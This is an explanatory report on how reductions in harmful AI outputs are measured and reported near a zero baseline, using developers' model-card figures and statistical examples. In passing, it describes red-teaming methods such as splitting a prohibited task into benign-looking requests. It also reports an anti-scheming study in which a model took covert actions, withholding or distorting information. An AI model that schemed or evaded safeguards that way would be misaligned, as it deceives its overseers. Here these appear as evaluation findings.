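# Reporting reductions in harmful AI outputs when the baseline rate is near zero

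## What does a percentage reduction in harmful outputs mean?

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, test their models for harmful outputs, such as fake news stories or instructions for making a weapon. Some tests use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat the model's safeguards. Testing with jailbreaks is called red teaming. Developers and outside evaluators often report progress as a percentage. For example, a company might say that its new model produces 75% fewer harmful outputs than the last one.

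A percentage reduction in harmful outputs compares an earlier rate with a later one. Its meaning depends on how testers measured each rate and how large the rates were. Recent models refuse most plainly harmful requests, so the rates are often a few percent or less, and a percentage reduction in such a small rate is easy to misread.

### From prompts to a rate

A harmful-output rate is the share of tested prompts or conversations in which the model produces output that a grader judges harmful. When the prompts are attempts to defeat the safeguards, this rate is called the attack success rate. To measure it, a tester collects the model's reply to each prompt in a set, and a grader, which may be a person or another model, marks each reply as harmful or not. The rate is the number of harmful replies, called the event count, divided by the number of prompts. For example, an event count of 4 on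 1,000 prompts gives a rate of 0.4%.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the procedure. A judge J takes a prompt and the model's reply and returns 1 for a successful attack or 0 for a failed one. In the simplest case, with one reply per prompt, the attack success rate is the average of these scores. The reply depends on the prompt, the model and the model's configuration, which includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message). The rate therefore describes a model in a particular configuration.

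A model's harmful-output rate can depend heavily on the setting in which it is tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test with harmful prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic reports the "harmless response rate", the share of prompts for which the reply did not facilitate the harm. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 had a harmless response rate of 94.67%, so 5.33% of its replies were harmful. With the instructions that Anthropic uses on its own website, the harmless response rate was 99.53%, so 0.47% were harmful.

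A harmful-output rate also depends on the prompts used to measure it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that one of its main safety tests uses a deliberately difficult set of prompts, built around cases that the company's existing models did not yet handle well. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A harmful-output rate of 2% on such a set would not mean that 2% of ordinary conversations produce harmful outputs.

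The measured rate of harmful outputs can also change a lot depending on the grader. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) held the models' replies fixed and changed only the grading. They used 520 harmful requests from a public list to attack two of Meta's Llama models, then ran eight automated graders over the 1,040 replies. One of the researchers also labelled every reply by hand and found 48 successful attacks, or 4.6%. For the 520 replies from the newer model, Llama-3, the automated graders gave rates from 1.9% to 7.7%, or 10 to 40 harmful replies, compared with 26 in the hand count.

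Both the low-scoring and the high-scoring grader made errors that followed a pattern. The low-scoring grader mostly missed misinformation, such as fake reviews. The high-scoring one flagged 34 replies that humans had not labeled harmful, and nearly all of these were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. A developer who used the high-scoring grader for last year's test and the low-scoring one for this year's could report a fall from 40 to 10, a 75% reduction, for a model that had not changed.

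Even with a single grader, the measured rate depends on how strict the standard is. One grader in the same study scored replies from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% when the researchers counted every score of 3 or more as a success, and 1.3% when they counted only the top score. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly to see more kinds of failure. Its grading flagged one reply in which the model refused to name a drug dose and then described how to make an injection safer. Another company could reasonably have passed some replies of that kind.

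For this reason, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) asks researchers to state what they count as success, which might be a policy breach, the mere absence of a refusal, useful help toward a prohibited goal, or a completed task. It also asks them to state whether a percentage counts single answers or requests that succeed at least once in several attempts. In the examples below, each prompt gets one reply, and the prompts, settings and grader are the same in both tests.

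### Four ways to state the change

Suppose a model gives 4 harmful outputs in 1,000 prompts, and its successor gives 1 in 1,000. The earlier rate, 0.4%, is the baseline, and the new rate is 0.1%. (A baseline can also be the rate of the same model without its protections.) There are four common ways to express the difference.

Percent change is the new rate minus the baseline rate, divided by the baseline rate, times 100. Here that is (0.1 − 0.4) / 0.4 × 100, or −75%. Reports usually drop the minus sign and call the result a 75% reduction or, more exactly, a 75% relative reduction.

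Percentage-point change is the new rate minus the baseline rate. A fall from 0.4% to 0.1% is a change of −0.3 percentage points, or 3 fewer harmful outputs for every 1,000 prompts.

The rate ratio is the new rate divided by the baseline rate. Here it is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, so the new model produces harmful output a quarter as often as the old one. A ratio of 1 would mean no change.

Log change is the natural logarithm of the rate ratio. A fall from 4 to 1 has a rate ratio of 0.25, so its log change is ln(0.25), or about −1.386. This is twice the log change of a halving, −0.693, because a fall from 4 to 1 is two halvings. Log change is 0 when the rate stays the same and positive when it rises. For small changes, it is nearly the same as percent change written as a decimal. Tornqvist, Vartia and Vartia (1980), who recommend log change for economics in *How Should Relative Changes Be Measured?*,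 show that a fall of 1% is a log change of −0.01005, while a fall of 90% is a log change of −2.303.

Now take a much worse model. It gives 400 harmful outputs in 1,000 prompts, and its successor gives 100.

| Measure | 4 in 1,000 falls to 1 in 1,000 | 400 in 1,000 falls to 100 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Percent change | −75% | −75% |
| Percentage-point change | −0.3 points | −30 points |
| Rate ratio | 0.25 | 0.25 |
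| Log change | −1.386 | −1.386 |

Three of the four rows are identical because the rate ratio, percent change, and log change all contain the same information. The percent change is the rate ratio minus 1, multiplied by 100, and the log change is the logarithm of the rate ratio. Only the percentage-point change requires the rates themselves.

Medical statisticians make the same distinction. In *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the reviewers' handbook from the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) divide measures of a treatment's effect into ratio measures and difference measures. Their "risk ratio" is the rate ratio above (they try to reserve "rate" for events over a period of time). Their "risk difference", also called the absolute risk reduction, corresponds to the percentage-point change.

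No measure of relative change can tell the two columns apart if, as Tornqvist and colleagues require, it does not depend on the unit of measurement. In their proof, the measure is C(x, y), where x is the old value and y the new one, both above zero. The requirement is that C(ax, ay) = C(x, y) for any positive a. Setting a = 1/x gives C(x, y) = C(1, y/x), which depends only on the ratio of the two values. The right-hand column of the table is the left-hand column with both rates multiplied by 100, so the measure must give the same value for both. A reader who wants to know whether the improvement was 3 outputs per 1,000 or 300 per 1,000 needs the percentage-point change or the two rates.

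It also matters which rate the percentage refers to, since many developers publish the share of safe replies. In Anthropic's test without a system prompt, the earlier model Claude Opus 5 had a harmless response rate of 96.34%, against 94.67% for Fable 5.1. In relative terms, the harmless rate fell by 1.7%, while the harmful-output rate rose by about 46%, from 3.66% to 5.33%. Both percentages correctly describe the same replies. The change is 1.67 percentage points for either rate, and Anthropic describes the gap in percentage points.

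### Two meanings of "near zero"

People who say that a harmful-output rate is near zero may mean that the rate is small or that it is based on few harmful outputs. The two often occur together, but not always. A rate of 0.4% can come from 4 harmful outputs in 1,000 prompts or from 400 in 100,000. A high rate can also be based on few harmful outputs, such as a rate of 40% from 4 harmful outputs in 10 prompts.

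All four measures are the same whether harmful outputs fall from 4 in the old model to 1 in the new one in a test of 1,000 prompts, or from 400 to 100 in a test of 100,000. In both tests, the percent change is −75%, the percentage-point change is −0.3, the rate ratio is 0.25 and the log change is −1.386.

A published rate also doesn't show how many harmful outputs were counted. In Anthropic's child-safety test without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 had a harmless response rate of 99.90% on single harmful requests, so its harmful-output rate was 0.10%. That rate could come from one harmful reply in 1,000 prompts or 50 in 50,000. The table doesn't include counts, but the margin of error is ±0.15 percentage points, which is larger than the rate itself and suggests that there were few harmful replies.

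The size of a test also limits which rates it can show. Anthropic's new test for influence operations (coordinated campaigns that may use fake accounts or personas) has 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each. If each conversation counts once, one harmful conversation out of 160 is a rate of 0.625%. The test can't show any rate between zero and 0.625%, so it couldn't detect a fall from 0.4% to 0.1%.

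A percentage reduction is calculated by dividing the difference between two rates by the baseline rate. The same difference therefore produces a larger percentage when the baseline is smaller, and the percentage is undefined when the baseline is zero. How much a reduction matters is a separate judgement that depends on the severity and number of the harmful outputs. Three fewer per 1,000 prompts may matter little if the outputs are crude jokes and a great deal if they are working instructions for a weapon. Over a million prompts like those in the test, a fall from 0.4% to 0.1% would mean 3,000 fewer harmful outputs. These questions would remain even if the tester had run ten million prompts and knew both rates almost exactly.

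When a test records only a few harmful outputs, a drop in their number may not mean that the model improved. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the attack success rate in a test as an estimate of the probability that an attack of the relevant kind succeeds, which nobody observes directly. Two tests of the same unchanged model can give different counts by luck. Luck is a poor explanation for a drop from 400 to 100, but a plausible one for a drop from 4 to 1. In the second case, the 95% confidence interval for the change (a range computed so that, over repeated tests, it contains the true value 95% of the time) is wide enough to include an increase in harmful outputs. Testing 100,000 prompts instead of 1,000 would make it much clearer whether the model improved. Rewriting −75% as a log ratio of −1.386 would not, because both numbers come from the same five harmful outputs.

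## How do AI developers report these changes?

Developers mostly report safety results in a model card or system card, a document released with a new model that describes how the company built and tested it. In its cards, Google reports the change in a rate but not the underlying rates, while Anthropic lists the rates for several models side by side. Some announcements give the reduction as a multiple, such as "thirtyfold".

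### Google's model cards

Google DeepMind's model cards for Gemini include a short table that compares each new model with an earlier one. One line, "text to text safety", comes from an automated test of whether the model's written replies break Google's content policies on matters such as hate speech, harassment and instructions for dangerous activities. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists −10.4% on this line, compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google doesn't give the rate for either model.

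If the entry is a percentage-point change, the harmful-output rate fell by 10.4 points, for example from 15% to 4.6%. If it is a percent change, the rate fell by about a tenth, for example from 15% to 13.4%. Google describes its scores as "an absolute percentage increase or decrease in performance", and the word "absolute" suggests percentage points. The same phrase appears in the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) and the card for *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026).

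In July 2026 Google made the unit clearer. In the cards for *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*, the results column is headed "percentage point increase/decrease", although the entries still end in a percent sign. In the cards for *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the entries end in "pp". The sentence about an "absolute percentage" still appears above all four tables, so the older entries are probably percentage points too.

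| New model | Date of card | Earlier model | Text-to-text safety | Google's overall summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | −10.4% | "outperforms" |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.1% | "outperforms" |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | +0.10% | "outperforms" |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | −3.9% | "outperforms" |
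| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −8.14% | "outperforms" |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.35% | "outperforms" |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | +1.17pp | "performs similarly" |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.4pp | "performs similarly" |

A 10.4% decrease in performance on this line is an improvement, despite the wording, because a lower score means fewer policy violations. Readers of the Gemini 3 Pro card had to infer this from the colours (green for improvements, red for regressions) or from the note "non-egregious", which Google attached to some of the positive numbers. Google added the words "lower is better" to its tables in July 2026.

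In May 2025, TechCrunch reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash had regressed by 4.1% on text-to-text safety and 9.6% on image-to-text safety. It repeated Google's figures without specifying whether they were percentage points or relative changes. If the earlier model had broken the policies in 5% of its text replies, a rise of 4.1 percentage points would take that rate to 9.1%, while a relative rise of 4.1% would take it to only 5.2%.

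### What a change without a rate can tell a reader

If the entries are percentage points and each score is the share of replies that break a policy, then Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was at least 10.4%, because it fell by 10.4 points and a rate can't fall below zero. By the same reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rate was at least 8.14%. Neither baseline would then be near zero.

The smaller changes are much less informative. Gemini 3.6 Flash improved on Gemini 3.5 Flash by 1.35 percentage points, so the older model's rate must have been at least 1.35%. The published number doesn't show whether that rate was exactly 1.35%, in which case the new model produced no harmful outputs on this test, or, for example, 27%, in which case it produced only 5% fewer than the older model.

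An increase doesn't set a lower limit on the baseline. Gemini 3.7 Flash's rate was 1.17 points higher than Gemini 3.6 Flash's, which could have been anything from zero upward.

| If Gemini 3.6 Flash's rate was | Gemini 3.7 Flash's rate was | Percent change | Log change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.17% | undefined | undefined |
| 1% | 2.17% | +117% | +0.775 |
| 5% | 6.17% | +23% | +0.210 |
| 20% | 21.17% | +6% | +0.057 |

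Producing more than twice as many harmful outputs as the previous model is a serious regression, but a 6% increase may just be chance. Google DeepMind says the model performed "similarly", which would be fair for the bottom row and hard to defend for the second. Nobody outside the company can tell which row is closest to the truth. Switching to log change wouldn't help, because calculating it also requires the two rates.

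The published changes also give little indication of the test's size. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose by 0.10 points. If both models answered the same prompts once each, the test must have had at least about 950 prompts, because in a smaller test a single reply would move the rate by more than 0.10 points. The change would amount to one reply in a test of that size and about 100 replies in a test of 100,000 prompts. Google publishes neither the number of prompts nor a margin of error.

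Google DeepMind's verbal summaries don't make up for the missing baseline rates. Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 3.1 Pro "outperforms" the earlier model on safety, although its text and multilingual scores got slightly worse (by 0.10 and 0.11) while its image score got slightly better (by 0.33). These summaries are overall judgements, so one worse score doesn't make them false, but their wording can be loose. When Gemini 3.6 Flash's multilingual score improved by 5.45 points, Google DeepMind said that the model outperformed its predecessor. When Gemini 3.8 Flash's multilingual score got worse by 5.4 points, Google DeepMind said that the model had "regressed slightly". "Slightly" may be reasonable if the baseline was 40%, since 5.4 points is then a relative rise of 13.5%, but if the baseline was 1%, the rate rose to more than six times its earlier level.

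### Google's two caveats

Google attaches two warnings to these tables. One is that it keeps improving its tests, so the results are "not directly comparable" with those in earlier cards. Each entry in the column above compares two models on one version of the test, so the series can't show a trend. For example, the sum of −1.35 and 1.17, which would make Gemini 3.7 Flash 0.18 points better than Gemini 3.5 Flash, has no clear meaning if Google changed the prompts or the grader between July and August.

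It makes sense to replace a test that every model passes, because it is no longer informative, and to fix a grader with known errors. But these changes make the missing rates a bigger problem, because a reader can't fill in one card's baseline from another card.

The other warning concerns the grader. Google expects its automated results to vary, so staff review the flagged content by hand. Google repeatedly reports in its model cards that the losses were overwhelmingly either false positives or not egregious, which may well be why a rise of 1.17 points didn't worry anyone there. False positives are harmless replies that the grader marked as harmful, so they should be removed from the count, but violations that aren't egregious should stay in it. Google doesn't say how many of the flagged replies fell into each group, so a reader can't correct the score. It also describes this finding only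 for losses. If the grader makes mistakes on harmless replies, some of the improvements could consist of false positives too.

Google publishes less about other kinds of testing. Specialists outside the model team try to provoke harmful replies by hand, and each model must meet a threshold for child safety before launch. Google reports that Gemini 3 Pro and its successors met the thresholds but doesn't publish them. Google DeepMind says that Gemini 3 Pro was less vulnerable to jailbreaks than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It calls jailbreaks an open research problem and gives no attack success rate for either model.

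### Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic publishes the rates. Its system card for Fable 5.1 came out on September 1, 2026, about two months before the company announced the next version in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The main table for single harmful requests covers five models, each with a margin of error. Converted from harmless response rates, the harmful-output rates are:

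| Model | Without a system prompt | On Anthropic's website |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% (± 0.73) | 0.47% (± 0.08) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% (± 0.16) | 1.46% (± 0.14) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% (± 0.15) | 0.80% (± 0.07) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% (± 0.21) | 0.46% (± 0.07) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.91% (± 0.20) | not available there |

Readers can use this table to compute any of the four measures for any pair of models, including pairs that Anthropic doesn't discuss. One such pair is Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, the two most recent releases at the time. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1's rate was about 46% higher than Opus 5's, and Anthropic traces most of the gap to requests about illegal substances. But on the company's website, Fable 5.1's rate was 0.99 percentage points lower, which is a relative reduction of 68%, a rate ratio of 0.32 and a log change of −1.13.

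A company that published only changes could have reported either "68% fewer harmful replies" or "46% more harmful replies", and both would be correct for the same two models. The 68% reduction is fairly robust to the margins of error. It is 58% if we take the ends of the margins that make the fall smallest (0.55% against 1.32%), and 76% if we take the opposite ends.

On the website, the rates for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are 0.46% and 0.47%, a relative rise of about 2% that is well within the margin of error. The rates for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 3.06% and 2.91%, seem to come from the same underlying model, because Anthropic releases each generation of Fable and Mythos as one model with two levels of safeguards and ran these tests without the extra safeguards. The 5% relative reduction between them therefore doesn't reflect an improvement.

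Anthropic also reruns its older models when it updates a test, and notes that their figures differ from those in previous cards as a result. As with Google, readers can't directly compare figures from different cards, but each card contains its own baseline.

In the same card's child-safety table, Fable 5 gave no harmful replies to single requests without a system prompt. Fable 5.1's harmful-reply rate was 0.10%, an increase that cannot be expressed as a percent change because the baseline is zero.

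The main omission from Anthropic's single-turn tables is the number of prompts. In principle, a reader can estimate it from the margin of error. For a rate p measured on n independent replies, the usual 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving for n gives about 3,600 replies for Fable 5.1 without a system prompt, about 28,000 for the same model on the website, and about 53,000 for Opus 5 without a system prompt.

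Such different numbers of replies would be odd for what Anthropic presents as one test. The models' settings may explain part of the difference, because Anthropic combined results with and without "thinking" (written reasoning before the answer) for models that offer both, while Fable 5.1 always uses it. That might double the number of replies for the older models, but it can't account for a fourteenfold difference. Anthropic may also have calculated the margins in a way that allows for similar prompts in different languages. The table doesn't give a confidence level, so the margins may not be 95% intervals. Reporting the number of harmful replies and the total number of replies in each row would settle the question.

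### Counts from outside testers

Anthropic publishes counts for some outside tests. Gray Swan, a security company, ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 with 100 harmful queries and 100 dual-use queries, meaning requests for information with both legitimate and harmful uses. The attacker got useful information for two of the dual-use queries and none of the harmful ones. From these counts, readers can calculate that the attacker succeeded on 1% of all queries and that one more success would have raised the rate to 1.5%.

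The number of reported breaks also depends on what testers count as a break. Another contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on known software vulnerabilities, and sent more than 6,500 requests. It reported 11 candidate breaks of the safeguards. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that one consisted of finding and fixing a vulnerability, which its policy allows. In the other 10, the testers had split the task into requests that looked defensive or educational, each of which the policy also allows. Four of those 10 sessions ended in a working attack, each produced with the help of a second, weaker model.

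The event count is 11, 10, 4 or 0, depending on the definition. Anthropic favours the strictest definition, under which the safeguards held, and explains why. Someone more worried about attackers who combine several models might prefer 4. If the next model's testers reported 2 events under one definition, a developer could present that as a fall of 82% from 11, a fall of 50% from 4, or a rise from zero. Anthropic's account at least lets readers see the choice of definition. The rate also depends on whether the denominator is the 6,500 requests, the number of sessions or the number of tasks.

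When successful jailbreaks are this rare, developers also report how severe the worst one was. Anthropic judges a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. By that standard, it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also has a section on how the company evaluates the severity of jailbreaks. A severity rating avoids dividing by a small number, and for a weapons-related jailbreak it may be more informative than a rate. A rate is still needed to judge whether ordinary harmful replies have become rarer.

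Anthropic also uses vague words in its summaries. It wrote that the share of harmless replies was "slightly lower" for Opus 5.5, released later in September 2026, than for Opus 5. Unlike with Google's "slightly", readers can find the starting rate, because the earlier card gives one for Opus 5. Roughly 3.7% of its replies were harmful without a system prompt, though the test may have changed since then.

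### A thirtyfold reduction

A fold reduction is the baseline rate divided by the new rate, which is the inverse of the rate ratio. A well-known example in AI safety is in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, published in September 2025. They trained OpenAI's model o3 to reason about written rules against deception before acting, then measured how often it took "covert actions", such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that mattered to its task. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4%, which OpenAI described as a roughly thirtyfold reduction. For a smaller model, o4-mini, the rate fell from 8.7% to 0.3%.

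OpenAI's reported fold reduction for o3 is accurate, since the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% and 13 divided by 0.4 is 32.5. In this report's four measures, the percent change is −96.9%, the percentage-point change is −12.6, the rate ratio is 0.031 and the log change is −3.48. Readers can do these calculations because OpenAI gave both rates. They can't do the same for its claim a month later to have cut undesirable replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%, which it gave without the underlying rates.

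The percent change is stable because the 13% baseline is well above zero. A fold reduction divides by the new rate, which is near zero, so rounding alone can change it. A published 13% could be anything from 12.5% to 13.5%, and 0.4% anything from 0.35% to 0.45%, so the true fold reduction in the test could be anywhere from 28 to 39. The percent change stays between −96.4% and −97.4%.

The same thing would happen if another round of training cut o3's rate from 0.4% to 0.2%. The thirtyfold reduction would become 65-fold, which sounds like another large improvement, while the percent change would go from −96.9% to −98.5%. In a test of 1,000 runs, the difference would be two covert actions. If the rate reached zero, the fold reduction would be undefined, but the percent change would be exactly −100%. Fold reductions therefore look most impressive, and are least stable, when a developer has nearly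 eliminated the behaviour.

The table lists what accompanied each of these results. The last row refers to the headline figures for o3.

| Result | Rates given | Counts given | Margin of error | Unit of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, November 2025 to May 2026 | No | No | No | "Absolute percentage" |
| Google DeepMind, July to September 2026 | No | No | No | Percentage points |
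| Anthropic, single harmful requests to Fable 5.1 | Yes, for five models | No | Yes | Percentage points |
| Anthropic, Gray Swan's 200 queries to Fable 5.1 | Can be calculated, for one model | Yes | No | No change given |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research, covert actions by o3 | Yes, before and after | No | No | Fold reduction |

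## Why does percent change mislead when the baseline is close to zero?

Some of the faults of percent change come from the formula itself, so they would remain even if developers published every rate and count. To separate these faults from the effects of chance, suppose testers have run so many prompts that they know both rates exactly.

### Dividing by a small number

If p0 is the baseline rate and p1 is the new rate, percent change is 100 × (p1/p0 − 1). The table shows the percent change for a rise of 0.1 percentage points, or one more harmful output per 1,000 prompts, from five baselines.

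| Baseline rate | New rate | Percent change | Percent change if the baseline were 0.001 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.1% | +1% | +1.01% |
| 1% | 1.1% | +10% | +10.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | +100% | +102% |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | +1,000% | +1,122% |
| 0% | 0.1% | undefined | – |

The absolute rise is the same in every row, but a headline could report it as 1% or 1,000%. Economists call this the low base effect, in which a small change from a low starting point becomes a large percentage.

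The last column keeps the new rate fixed and lowers the baseline by one harmful output per 100,000 prompts. From a baseline of 10%, this hardly alters the percent change. From a baseline of 0.01%, it adds 122 percentage points. The derivative of p1/p0 − 1 with respect to p0 is −p1/p0². Its size is about 10 in the top row and 110,000 in the fourth. It is negative because a lower baseline gives a higher result, and the square in the denominator makes the effect grow quickly near zero.

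Even when testers know the rates exactly, percent change from a near-zero baseline can depend heavily on the grader, because the grader affects the baseline. Suppose a stricter grader marks one more reply per 1,000 as harmful for both models. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% becomes a rise from 0.2% to 0.3%, and the percent change drops from +100% to +50%. With the same stricter grader, a rise from 10% to 10.1% would stay at about +1%.

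Percent change is less sensitive to small differences in the baseline when the reduction is large, because the final rate, p1, is small. A fall from 0.4% to 0.1% is a change of −75%, and if the baseline were 0.39%, the change would be −74.4%. A fall to exactly zero is −100% from any baseline.

Percent change is undefined when the baseline is zero, even if the rate stays at 0%, so it can't distinguish a rise from 0% to 0.1% from a rise from 0% to 40%. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) found the same problem in standard measures of forecasting error, several of which gave infinite or undefined values on ordinary data such as a company's monthly sales of a lubricant. Zeros can be common in AI research too. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' predictions with the number of people who completed academic programs. The true number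 was zero in 209 of 608 cases, so the study couldn't use ordinary percentage error.

Some statistical agencies withhold percentages when the base is too small. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which publishes crime figures for England and Wales, gives no percentage change in police-recorded crime when the base is below 50 offences. Under a similar rule, a developer with a baseline rate of 0.4% would have to test 12,500 prompts to reach 50 harmful outputs. But the rule wouldn't remove the low base effect. In a test of 100,000 prompts, a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% is a rise from 100 harmful outputs to 200, so the base is well above the threshold and the percent change is still 100%.

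### Rises look bigger than falls

A harmful-output rate that goes from 0.1% to 0.2% rises by 100%. If the rate returns to 0.1% in the next model, it falls by only 50%, because the baseline is now 0.2%. Adding the two changes gives a 50% rise, even though the rate is back where it started.

Undoing a rise of c percent takes a fall of 100c / (100 + c) percent. A 0.99% fall undoes a 1% rise, so the asymmetry is easy to ignore when changes are small, but a 90% fall undoes a 900% rise. Large relative changes are common when the baseline is near zero because a few extra harmful outputs per 1,000 can multiply the rate.

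Tornqvist and colleagues call this asymmetry an "annoying property" and illustrate it with two prices, 200 and 250 Finnish marks. The second price is 25% higher than the first, but the first is only 20% lower than the second. Comparing two companies' models raises the same problem when neither is the obvious baseline. If one model produces 50% fewer harmful outputs than the other, the other produces 100% more than the first. Log change avoids this problem because its size is the same in both directions.

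Increases and decreases also have different limits. No rate can fall by more than 100%. A rise is limited too, because at most every reply can be harmful. Higgins and colleagues point out that this limit depends on the baseline, since the rate ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the baseline rate. From a baseline of 50%, the rate can at most double, so percent change runs from −100% to +100%, while from a baseline of 0.1% it can reach +99,900%.

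Percent change makes an improvement look smaller than a setback by the same factor. A tenfold reduction in the harmful output rate is −90%, while a tenfold increase is +900%. If a developer follows one tenfold reduction with another, the total change goes from −90% to −99%. The second step looks like a small gain, although it removed nine tenths of the remaining harmful outputs.

### Averages across harm categories

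Safety tests often cover several categories of harm, and averaging the percent changes across them can mislead when some baselines are close to zero. Suppose a test has the same number of prompts about hate speech and about weapons.

| | Old model | New model | Percent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 40% | 20% | −50% |
| Weapons | 0.1% | 0.3% | +200% |
| Both categories together | 20.05% | 10.15% | −49.4% |

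Suppose a new model gives 200 harmful outputs per 1,000 prompts in one category, down from 400, and 3 per 1,000 in another, up from 1. The percent changes are −50% and +200%, so their mean is +75%. A developer who reported that mean would announce a 75% rise in harmful outputs, even though the total across both categories fell by about half, from 401 to 203.

A simple mean of the two percent changes gives the wrong overall change because it weights them equally. The correct weight for each is its category's share of the old harmful outputs. Hate speech made up 400 of the 401, so its −50% should get 99.75% of the weight instead of half.

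If we reverse the comparison and go from the new model to the old one, hate speech rises by 100% and weapons outputs fall by 67%, for a mean of +17%. The averages therefore imply, absurdly, that each model is worse than the other. In the simplest version of this problem, given by Higgins and colleagues, a halving and a doubling should cancel, but the mean of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25.

Having more categories makes this worse because a rate can't fall by more than 100%. With ten categories, eliminating all harmful outputs in one of them lowers the mean percent change by only 10 points. If nine categories fell from 40% to zero and the tenth rose from 0.1% to 1%, the nine falls of 100% and the one rise of 900% would average to zero. If the tenth category had started at zero, its percent change would be undefined, and the developer could calculate an average only by leaving out the one category that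 got worse.

Researchers who compare computer speeds have argued about such averages for decades. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, warned that dividing results by a baseline and then taking their ordinary mean leads to mistaken conclusions. Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, adds that the choice of baseline can change which system ranks first. In the example above, a model identical to the old one would score 0% and rank ahead of the new model, even though it would produce almost twice as many harmful outputs as the new model.

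AI papers still average relative changes, sometimes with a warning. *Prompt2Skill* (2026), which presents a method for improving AI models' performance, reports an average relative gain of 36.1% over its "Direct" baseline across 19 combinations of model and test. It notes that a combination with a small baseline score can contribute a large relative change. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) gives an example with two tasks whose ratios are 0.5 and 21. The mean is 10.75, which describes neither task. The 21 comes from counts of 20 and 0, with one added to each to avoid dividing by zero.

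A common alternative is the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the ratios. *fev-bench* (2025), a set of tests for forecasting models, uses it partly because ratios of 1/2 and 2 then cancel out. But in the hate speech and weapons example, the geometric mean would still show a 22% rise, because it also gives the two categories equal weight.

Whether equal weight is wrong depends on the purpose of the average. Nematallah recommends the geometric mean when relative changes matter equally in every category, and an ordinary mean of the measured values when absolute changes matter. If each harmful output counts the same, the developer should average the rates, which gives the fall from 20.05% to 10.15%. But this average doesn't show that harmful replies about weapons tripled, and many people would consider those far worse than hate speech. A developer who agrees can give weapons more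 weight and explain why. The mean percent change gives weapons a large influence only because their baseline is small, and it would do the same for a rare category of mild insults.

### Counting harmless replies instead

A drop in harmful outputs from 1% to 0.1% is a 90% reduction, but the same change raises harmless outputs from 99% to 99.9%, an increase of only about 0.9%.

The percent reduction in harmful outputs and the percent gain in harmless outputs have the same numerator, p0 − p1, but the first divides it by p0 and the second by 1 − p0. The first is therefore (1 − p0)/p0 times as large as the second. They are equal at a baseline of 50%, but the first is 99 times as large at 1% and 999 times as large at 0.1%, so the choice of which outputs to count matters most when harmful outputs are rare.

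Medical researchers have known about this problem since at least 1958, when the biostatistician Mindel Sheps asked whether to count the living or the dead. Huitfeldt (2022) explains in *Mindel C. Sheps* that she proposed counting the dead when a treatment lowers the risk of death and the living when something raises it. The idea is that a vaccine can only help people who would otherwise have fallen ill, while a poison can only harm people who would otherwise have stayed well.

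Under this rule, an AI developer would report a drop in the rate of harmful outputs from 1% to 0.1% as a 90% fall in harmful outputs, but a rise from 0.1% to 1% as a 0.9% fall in harmless ones. If the update made no reply safer, the 0.9% is the share of previously harmless replies that became harmful. The rule is still a poor choice for safety announcements, because it would let a developer describe a tenfold increase in harmful outputs as a change of less than 1%.

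Higgins and colleagues suggest a simpler rule of thumb, counting whichever outcome is less common. For recent models, that usually means counting harmful outputs, whether the model improved or got worse. They also cite evidence from medicine that, for treatments meant to prevent a bad outcome, risk ratios vary less between studies when researchers count the bad outcome rather than its absence. A fixed rule at least stops developers from choosing the more flattering denominator after seeing the results.

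### When percent change is the right measure

A percentage reduction from a low baseline can still be accurate. If testers know that a rate fell from 0.02% to 0.01%, they can correctly say that it halved, just as they could after a fall from 40% to 20%.

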